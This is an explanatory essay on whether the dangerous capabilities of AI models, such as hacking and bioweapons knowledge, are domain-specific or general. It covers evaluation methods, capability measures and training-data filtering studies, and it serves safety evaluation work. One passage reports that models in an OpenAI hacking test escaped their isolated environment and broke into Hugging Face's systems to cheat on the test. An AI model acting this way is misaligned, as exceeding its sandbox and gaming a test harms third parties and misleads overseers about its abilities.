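# Classifying AI capabilities as domain-specific or general for dangerous-capability evaluation

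## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and why breadth matters to them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations on new models, usually before release, and group them by hazard, such as hacking or biological and chemical weapons. When a model does well in one hazardous domain, this grouping doesn't show whether the skill is specific to that domain or comes from abilities that would be just as useful in another.

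One example is a December 2026 result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built a simulated company network (a "cyber range") called Zero Energy for models to attack. It had stronger security controls than an earlier AISI range, and its designers had planted no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run with no human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and roughly $50 of computing. The conditions favored the model, since AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start.

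Even if an evaluator takes the result at face value, what she should worry about depends on which abilities explain it. Breaking into a network takes knowledge of software flaws and of how companies lay out their systems, as well as the ability to follow a plan for hours, notice dead ends and try something else. That planning ability might also help someone grow a virus, but knowledge of network protocols would not. The evaluator can therefore focus on cyber safeguards if network knowledge explains the score, but she has reason to rerun the biology tests if planning does.

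### Capability, propensity and elicitation

The idea of a separate class of tests for such hazards goes back to Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), whose *Model evaluation for extreme risks* focused on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to test what a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations to test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities mixes recognisable fields, such as cyber-offense and weapons acquisition, with long-horizon planning, which they describe as working across many domains and carrying over to new settings. They left out generically useful skills such as understanding text, but acknowledged that these could matter too.

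Evaluators have since moved towards asking what a model changes for a particular person or group. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, states, "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." On this account, an evaluator should specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and which obstacle the model removes. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone who has no centrifuges.

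A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone has properly prompted, equipped and motivated it, as opposed to what it does by default. Its *propensity* is how likely it is to do something it is able to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident showed that the models were capable of the break-in and had some propensity to use such means to get a better score.

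Capability is hard to infer from a test because the result depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from one benchmark (a standardised test for comparing models), on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Switching off safeguards, as AISI did, serves the same purpose, since a refusal would hide what the model can do.

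### The usual domains

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from an industry body of AI developers, lists three areas that companies typically test: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and autonomous AI research and development. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. There is less agreement about including persuasion, but Shevlane and colleagues had it on their list, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes influence and manipulation among the risks of malicious use.

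The tests differ considerably by domain. For hacking, evaluators use puzzle-like "capture the flag" exercises and full cyber ranges such as Zero Energy. In biology they rely more on question sets. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes two of these sets. LAB-Bench has over 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and VCT has 322 questions by virologists about practical laboratory know-how. Biology also has *uplift studies*, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. For autonomy, developers give models real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, or research engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted. One persuasion test from Google DeepMind is a game in which the model must get an unsuspecting human to say a particular word.

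These domains are categories of harm and may not correspond to distinct skills. For example, fixing a bug in someone else's program counts as evidence about autonomy in one test suite, but the same skill is clearly relevant to finding bugs to exploit.

### How training enters the picture

Whether a skill is confined to a domain depends partly on how the model learned it. Bengio and colleagues describe the main stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, giving it broad knowledge. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In *reinforcement learning*, they reward outputs they want and penalise ones they don't, which suits mathematics and programming because those answers are easy to check.

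The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the material and tasks used to train a model. For current models, computer code makes up a large share of it, while virologists' private notebooks presumably make up very little. A task is *out-of-distribution* when it differs from that material in some stated respect, such as topic, format, length or date. The respect has to be stated because a task can differ in one respect but not another. For example, a software flaw discovered after the developer finished collecting data is out-of-distribution in date, but flaws of the same type may be common in the training data.

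*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. A model that has memorised the answers can score 90% without being able to do anything new. Contamination can happen by accident, as when researchers post a biology test online and a developer's software collects the page, along with millions of others, to train the next model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some tests private for this reason. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats a score as evidence of capability only if the origin of the items is known and the reporting allows for contamination.

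### From threat model to safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation helps a developer decide whether to act on a risk. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual steps: work out how a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. The threshold is the score at which the developer has decided to act.

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might do what harm and by what route. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses the example of software developers with no security training who want to attack critical infrastructure. At this stage, analysts have to think of the routes that matter, but they don't have to assume that a model's skill at one task will carry over to another.

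Evaluators test models on a *proxy task*, a safe substitute for the harmful act. They cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that they can instead check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at the proxy is reassuring only if success at it is *necessary* for success at the real task. Otherwise, a model that fails the proxy might still enable the harmful task in another way.

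Passing a proxy test can also mislead evaluators. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in a laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. The studies also differed in other ways, so the contrast between written and laboratory tasks may not fully explain the different results. Still, an evaluator who saw only the written test would have been more alarmed than one who saw only the laboratory trial.

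Thresholds differ in how much they assume. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or one that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Because it refers to "many" systems, this level extends well beyond the systems in any test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold that is much easier to check. A developer would add safeguards once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones, an older AISI range, was distinguishable from zero over a set number of trials, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). This threshold is easier to apply and harder to dispute, but someone still has to explain why success on one simulated network is the right trigger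 for safeguards meant to protect all other networks.

Developers then add *safeguards*, which they usually fit to the hazard. In September 2026, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI trained the model to resist "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions, and it refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a sensible response to a high hacking score, but a developer who did not also re-evaluate biology or autonomy would be assuming that whatever raised the hacking score had improved only hacking.

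Current practice also relies on the opposite assumption. The Frontier Model Forum describes *relative capability assessments*, in which a developer compares a new model with an older one already judged safe enough. These assessments rely on tests of broad abilities such as mathematical reasoning, because scores on such tests tend to correlate with performance in specialised fields and developers want to avoid testing every dangerous field exhaustively. The Forum cautions that two models can perform similarly on general tests even when one is better in a narrow field that matters for risk. It also warns that extrapolating from benchmark scores becomes less reliable as a model nears a threshold.

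Where that comparison is inconclusive, developers can use *bottleneck assessments*, which test a specific skill that experts think an attacker needs to succeed, or *threat simulations*, which run through long parts of an attack. Simulations rely least on inferring performance on one task from performance on another, but they take more time and more people. So developers use general scores to predict particular hazards, and they also set safeguards separately for each hazard. Each practice may be right in some cases, but they rest on opposite assumptions about how broadly a capability applies across tasks.

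### The inference from test items to untested tasks

Dangerous-capability evaluations use a finite set of test items to predict success on real tasks that nobody tested. Part of that inference is ordinary statistics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

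Suppose a model answers 60% of 322 virology questions correctly, with each answer scored as right or wrong. As an estimate of the model's accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions, that 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 322), or about 2.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 65%. This uncertainty is modest, and more questions would reduce it.

But the calculation works only if the 322 questions are roughly a random draw from the pool. Real tasks, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, are not drawn from standardised test sets, and no standard error accounts for the uncertainty in generalising from test questions to real tasks. On the Zero Energy network, for example, the model succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its success rate *on that network* is above about 78% with 95% confidence. But the sample size is one for company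 networks in general and zero for planning a biological experiment.

Tests could overestimate or underestimate what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because tests leave out the complications of real work. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a proxy may be too narrow, and that a model may do much better with more freedom than it did in the test.

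*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests scoring how similar tasks are to one another, then requiring a proxy to predict results on reasonably similar tasks before anyone extends its findings to dissimilar ones. The suggested threshold is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results it was not fitted to. That threshold is not high, and meeting it on similar tasks is weak evidence about dissimilar ones. The proposal would at least force evaluators to state how far they are extrapolating.

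*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists open questions for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including how far results in one domain apply to another. An evaluator can investigate this by examining what the developer trained the model on, or by testing the model on tasks unlike those in its training. The two approaches may give different answers.

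## Two ways to define a general capability: by training and by behaviour

Evaluators using the *training criterion* classify a capability by whether it depends on training material from its own domain. If a model can break into networks only because its developer trained it on thousands of break-ins, the capability is domain-specific, however high the model scores. Evaluators using the *behavioural criterion* classify a capability by how far it holds up on tasks unlike those in training, regardless of how the model acquired it. Researchers developed much of the theory behind both criteria to define machine intelligence, so it needs some adapting before it is useful for judging danger.

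### Skill that developers can buy

The best-known case for the training criterion is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. It distinguishes skill, meaning how well a system performs a task, from *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how little help it needs to become good at new tasks. That help can be *priors*, the knowledge a system has before it starts learning, such as rules its programmers wrote into it, or *experience*, the data and practice it gets afterwards. With enough of either, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on priors, because its programmers supplied much of its chess knowledge. Its wins are good evidence of what IBM's engineers could do, but not of how the machine would have coped with another game. ARC Prize, which runs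 reasoning tests based on Chollet's ideas, still uses his definition of intelligence and warns that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill.

Chollet described three degrees of generalisation. A system with *local* generalisation can handle new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier trained on labelled cats and dogs recognises a cat that wasn't in its training data. *Broad* generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee. One of his examples is a household robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, and humans are the standard example. In hacking, a model with local generalisation could find new instances of a familiar type of bug, while one with broad generalisation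 could compromise networks whose layout and defences were new to it and to its developers. A model with extreme generalisation might work out how to sabotage a kind of machine that nobody had described to it.

He also gave a formula. Leaving aside some weights, the credit a system gets for reaching a set level of skill on a task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over the tasks of interest. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training data don't already supply. Priors and experience measure how much relevant information the system had at the start and how much it received in training.

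Suppose two models break into the same share of test networks, and both have priors of 0.1. Model A's developer trained it on a huge collection of similar break-ins, so its experience is 0.9 and its generalisation difficulty is only 0.1. Its credit is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1. Model B's training data included very few such break-ins, so its experience is 0.2 and its generalisation difficulty is 0.7. Its credit is 0.7 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or about 2.3, which is 23 times A's, although the two models are equally good at breaking into these networks. These numbers are invented; the real quantities depend on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general.

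One can doubt Chollet's definition of intelligence and still accept his point about skill gained from large amounts of training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. An evaluator needs only the weaker claim that a high score obtained with a lot of domain data is weak evidence about what the model can do in other domains.

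Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, drew a related contrast in 2020 between two approaches to building general AI. In the *task-based* approach, developers optimise systems for each task they want done. In the *generalisation-based* approach, systems learn to do new tasks with little or no task-specific training, by reusing what they learned elsewhere. Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot where data are plentiful, perhaps automating most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He thought it would be hard to use for jobs like running a company, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and their decisions depend on too much context to simulate.

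Hazardous domains also differ in how easily developers can generate practice for them. Developers can generate hacking practice in bulk because a computer can check whether an attack worked. They can't do that for growing a virus in a laboratory, where each attempt takes days of physical work. Under the training criterion, an evaluator would therefore have more reason to suspect a general ability if a model became good at guiding that laboratory work than if it became good at hacking.

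### The range of conditions under which a model succeeds

The behavioural criterion starts from the older philosophical question of what it means to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, consider a man named Kevin who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. The same is true if he is sorting the vases by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

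Their solution is a *conditional analysis*. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed across a range of test questions whenever they are best explained as directed at the task. Loosely, the model would succeed if it tried. The background conditions include the prompt and the software around the model, and an evaluator may choose whichever suit the model best, as in elicitation. A refusal doesn't count against the capability, because it isn't an attempt.

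Harding and Sharadin suggest checking whether a model is "trying" in this thin sense by changing the question in two ways. A change that matters to the task should change the output, and a change that doesn't matter should not. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to always output 57 would fail the first check.

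This kind of check exposed a failure in BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Researchers found that simple shortcuts explained much of its score, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples they wrote so that these shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin analyse whether a model has a capability at all, and when they ask what it can do in a particular deployment, they consider only variations in input that it could meet there. To judge how broad a capability is, an evaluator has to test a wider range of conditions. She might change the operating system on a test network, then the type of organisation, then replace the office computers with factory equipment, and record where the model stops succeeding.

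Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took this idea to its limit by scoring an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, which they call universal intelligence.

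Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It does extremely well at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little in any other. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which actions led to which rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. The formula does not depend on how an agent acquired its abilities.

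These weights reflect danger poorly, though. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight of one that takes 10, and a company network would take far more than 30. A model that could break into every company network but do nothing else would therefore score close to zero. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one member of a family in which the weights can be any non-negative numbers. An evaluator could give large weights to hospital networks and power grids and none to chess, but the score would then depend on her view of which environments matter.

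Even the original weights involve a choice, because the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter argue that reasonable machines differ only by a small constant, but *Universal Agent Mixtures* describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial". The concern seems fair, because an environment loses more than 99.9% of its weight if a change of machine adds 10 bits to its description.

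Nobody can compute Υ exactly, and Legg and Hutter presented it as a definition, leaving practical tests for later. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls Υ unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

Some more recent proposals are easier to apply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over "capability slices", which are groups of test items with similar conditions. A single failed item is not enough to diagnose a weakness, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused the failure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, recommends reporting what a system can handle rather than its average score. For a maze-solving program, that could be the size of the largest maze it reliably solves, which would not change if easy mazes were added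 to the test, although the average score would rise.

### Where the two criteria disagree

A capability may or may not depend on domain data, and the model's success may be confined or wide. That gives four combinations:

| Domain data | Success | Example | Training criterion | Behavioural criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Confined | A system trained to play Go that can do nothing else | Domain-specific | Domain-specific |
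| Present | Wide | A model that learned programming from millions of programs and can now work in a new programming language from its manual | Domain-specific | General |
| Absent | Wide | GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, doing well on many other language tasks | General | General |
| Absent | Confined | A model with no virology in its training that can apply a laboratory manual placed in its prompt, but only if the manual spells out every step | General | Domain-specific |

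In Ngo's GPT-2 example, OpenAI didn't train the model separately for each task, but the large amount of web text it used presumably included some translations and summaries, even though nobody had put them there on purpose. People are a clearer example because, as Ngo points out, neither evolution nor childhood gives them much practice at the jobs they do as adults.

The programming example matters more for danger. By the training criterion, the capability is domain-specific, because the model would not have it without the programs it learned from. But this does not make an unusual computer system written in an obscure language safe, since the model can attack systems unlike those it trained on. The behavioural criterion accounts for this.

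In the virology manual example, the training criterion makes the capability look broader than it is. The skill does not depend on virology data, so it must come from more general abilities, such as following instructions. But the model can help only people who already have a complete manual. A developer who had removed virology from the training data would learn that some risk remained, but would be wrong to conclude that the model could guide a novice through the whole process.

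### When a developer trains on nearly everything

The training criterion works best when training is narrow. Developers of current models collect text and code on almost every subject, then add practice on whatever tasks they can check. A model trained this way may have had domain data for every one of its skills. If each skill also depends on its own data, they all count as domain-specific under the training criterion, even when the model can hack networks, troubleshoot virology experiments and manipulate people. That classification would not make any of these skills less useful to an attacker.

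A defender of the criterion could reply that a model's ability doesn't necessarily depend on the domain material in its training data. A model may have read plenty about hacking, yet its hacking ability may still come mostly from general skill at programming and planning. That is true, so evaluators can't apply the criterion just by looking through a list of training data. They need to know what the model could do if the developer had left out the domain material. The most direct way to find out is to train another model without it, which is expensive for large models and impossible for anyone who lacks the data.

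The criterion is still useful for some decisions. If a skill depends on domain data, then filtering out that data should weaken the skill in the next model, and a competitor's model trained on different data may not have it. Both predictions are about other models, so to judge how dangerous the existing model is, an evaluator would do better to look at what it can do now.

### How far a task is from training

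The behavioural criterion also has a problem. Evaluators need some way to tell how much a task differs from those in training, and outsiders seldom have one. Harding and Sharadin observe that memorisation is especially hard to check in commercial models, because their developers keep the training data private. Evaluators can give a model part of a test item and see whether it can complete it from memory. Researchers studying causal reasoning showed that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset they might have used to test it. But this method is fallible, and because it is designed to catch copies of the test items, it would not reveal that a developer had trained the model on thousands of very similar problems.

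For example, an outside evaluator could build a simulated network from scratch, keep it secret and watch a model break in. She would know that the model had never seen this network, but not whether its developer had trained it on 10,000 simulated networks with the same kinds of weakness. If the developer had, the result shows local generalisation in Chollet's sense. If not, it may show much broader generalisation. Rewording the test items doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is unclear how much rewording would rule out memorisation.

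One response is to leave training out of the definition, as Legg and Hutter did, and measure only how many kinds of task the model can do. This would be enough if evaluators could test everything, but Burden explains that they can't, because the number of test items needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can differ. If networks varied in five respects, with ten options for each, there would be 100,000 combinations to try, and a sixth respect would make it a million. Evaluators therefore have to extrapolate from the combinations they tried, and how reliably they can do so depends heavily on whether the model succeeded on those combinations because they resembled its training.

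Memorised skills can also be dangerous. Harding and Sharadin allow that a model might lack an ability in general and still have it in a particular setting. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that sells only vases he has already seen. A model that had merely memorised published software flaws and how to exploit them would be useful to a criminal whose targets had not updated their software. The behavioural criterion would correctly classify that capability as narrow, but the capability would still need safeguards. Harding and Sharadin add that even a single success may be a cause for concern when a capability is harmful, so an evaluator may not want to require as much reliability as she would for other capabilities.

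### Where a domain ends

Both criteria require a prior decision about what counts as a domain, and that decision alone can determine whether a capability is classified as general or domain-specific. Suppose a developer trains a model on a huge amount of ordinary code but removes everything about hacking, and the model still turns out to be good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It is also good at fixing ordinary bugs but useless at virology.

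By both criteria, the same model's hacking capability can be general or domain-specific, depending on whether hacking counts as its own domain or as part of programming. If hacking is its own domain, the capability is general, because the model had no training material from that domain and succeeded at tasks unlike the ones it trained on. The capability is domain-specific if hacking is part of programming, since the model had plenty of training material from programming and fails at tasks outside it.

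Ngo noticed a milder version of this problem with AlphaZero, a game-playing system that trained by playing against itself and was later tested against humans, who play differently. Playing itself and playing humans could count as two tasks, with AlphaZero generalising from one to the other, or as one task with different opponents. The choice matters little here because the two are so similar, but with hacking and programming it could affect whether a company reports that its model has a dangerous general capability.

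Probably no fact about where hacking ends would settle the matter. An evaluator can avoid most of the difficulty by drawing the boundary to suit her decision. If she is deciding whether to rerun the biology tests after a high hacking score, she needs to know whether the skill extends from software to biology, and she can treat all of programming as one domain. If she is advising a developer on whether to remove hacking material from the training data, she needs to separate hacking from the rest of programming, because the removal will fail if ordinary code is enough to teach the skill. The same capability can be domain-specific for one decision and general for the other.

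She should also fix the boundary before she sees the results. Otherwise, anyone who wants to call a capability domain-specific can define the domain as whatever the model turned out to be good at.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Ngo treats his two routes as the ends of a spectrum, and the capabilities they produce also lie on a spectrum. A model's success rate may decline gradually as tasks become less familiar, and it usually won't drop from 100% to zero at the edge of a domain. Some kinds of unfamiliarity may also reduce it more than others. For example, a model might have little trouble with a new programming language but a lot with unfamiliar hardware.

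A capability can also be more general without being more dangerous. Suppose one model succeeds on 95% of familiar hacking tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while another succeeds on 50% and 45%. The second model's capability is in one sense more general, because it keeps nine-tenths of its performance when the tasks change, while the first keeps less than two-thirds. But the first model is more dangerous on both kinds of task because it succeeds more often. An evaluator who reports only which capability is "general" will direct attention to the wrong model. It would be better to report the success rates and what changed between the familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

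## Experiments that remove a domain from the training data or the model

Researchers apply the training criterion directly by comparing two models that differ only in whether they learned from material in the hazardous domain. If the model without that material lacks the hazardous ability but matches the other model on everything else, the ability depended on the material. If the model still has the ability, it depends on something broader, such as general reading skill or knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

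The scores in other subjects matter because removing a lot of text could make a model worse at everything. The filter also has to be thorough, since a model can keep an ability by learning it from material the filter missed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from English training documents because some of them contained snippets of French. Someone who thought all the French had been removed would have wrongly concluded that a model can learn French from English alone.

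### Filtering out weapons-related biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some with text relevant to biological weapons and some without it. Each had 6.9 billion *parameters* (the numbers, or weights, that a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount.

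O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the public Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its four-option questions to cover knowledge related to bioweapons without being harmful themselves. The benchmark is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

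On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but did not fall as close to chance, perhaps because some answers were still guessable. They showed no apparent overall loss on 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, or on tests of common sense and reading. For models of this size, the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio therefore seems to depend on a fairly small and identifiable part of the training data.

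A similar experiment at Anthropic had a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed a third of that margin. Scores on MMLU, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues give the model's size only as "medium" and do not state how much text they removed.

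Some of the remaining two-thirds could come from guessable questions, and some from documents that the filter missed, so it is not a reliable measure of general ability. The researchers also tried adding a second classifier, which had done best on their own labelled examples, but the combination slightly raised the weapons score. A filter that looks accurate on test documents may therefore work poorly on real ones.

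Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This can take a phrase such as "insert the catheter" out of an article and leave the rest. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous domain and tried to preserve biology. In a series of models with 521 million parameters, they removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did.

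After filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their free-text answers were also poor, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences or the humanities. This is roughly what one would expect if medical knowledge comes mainly from medical text and overlaps a little with biology.

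### How much of the neighbourhood has to go

An ability can depend on material just outside the domain, and detecting this takes more than one filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared two, using models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. One filter removed only those articles. A stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, and produced a model that was worse at predicting biology text than the first. Some of the first model's ability to predict biology text had therefore come from articles on other subjects. Removing biology alone also made a model worse at predicting text in the neighbouring subjects.

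Widening a filter in steps could tell an evaluator more than a single yes-or-no comparison. Suppose a model can still plan virology experiments after its developer filters virology out of the training data, but not after the rest of biology is also removed. Its ability is then broader than virology but narrower than general reasoning. The evaluator could report where the ability failed without deciding in advance what counts as the domain.

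Shilov and colleagues also tried keeping biology in the training data but confining it to weights that they could delete. They reserved a small part of each layer of the network and allowed the biology articles to change only that part. After training, they set those weights to zero. At the same level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model. One reason is that much of the unlabelled biology in other articles also ended up in the reserved weights.

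*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended this idea to several domains. Its method, GRAM, gives a model a removable module for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The main models had 800 million parameters and trained on about 16 billion tokens of general material, plus 40 million from each domain. Deleting a module had about the same effect as never training on that domain, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

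They measured what remained with a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the altered model) ÷ L⁻¹(loss of the ordinary model)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. L⁻¹ converts a loss into the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach it. A ratio of 1 means the altered model does as well as the ordinary model, and a ratio of 0 means it does no better than an untrained one.

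In a small trial with children's stories, the researchers filtered out all stories about deadlines. A model trained on the rest had a ratio of 0.65 on deadline stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model had after 65% of its training. A model can evidently learn from other stories most of what it needs to predict stories about deadlines. The ratio measures how much an ability depends on data from its own domain, at least when the ability is predicting text.

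An incomplete filter distorts this number. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, much of the domain material stayed in, and filtered models had a ratio of 0.85 on the domains the filter was meant to remove. The ratio was 0.60 with GRAM, which tends to collect unlabelled material in the right module. An evaluator who saw only the 0.85 could easily have overestimated how much of the ability came from general training.

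Topic labels may also miss some of the data that shapes a model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that removing data has effects beyond the data removed. It describes work in which one model acquired another's hidden bias by training on seemingly unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers, which a topic filter would not catch.

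### Whether larger models can fill the gap

So far, the evidence is that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, even though one might expect larger models to work out missing facts from everything else they know. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with any subject, while larger ones learn more that is specific to each subject.

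Rathi and Radford found the same trend. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. That gap is another reason to be careful about treating what survives a filter as general ability, since a cruder filter on the same data leaves far more of the ability intact.

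*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports something similar for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. The researchers steered hazardous knowledge into particular sub-networks and removed those sub-networks before release. Later training improved the released model's general ability without a matching rise in hazardous ability.

All these models are much smaller than the ones that worry evaluators. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and a model that weak may have been unable to deduce much from the biology that filtering left in. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that nobody has tried GRAM at the scale of the leading models and that the company hasn't used it in any product. The steady trend up to 5 billion parameters is encouraging,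 but failing to recall a fact is different from failing to work it out, and only tests on a model with strong reasoning could tell the two apart.

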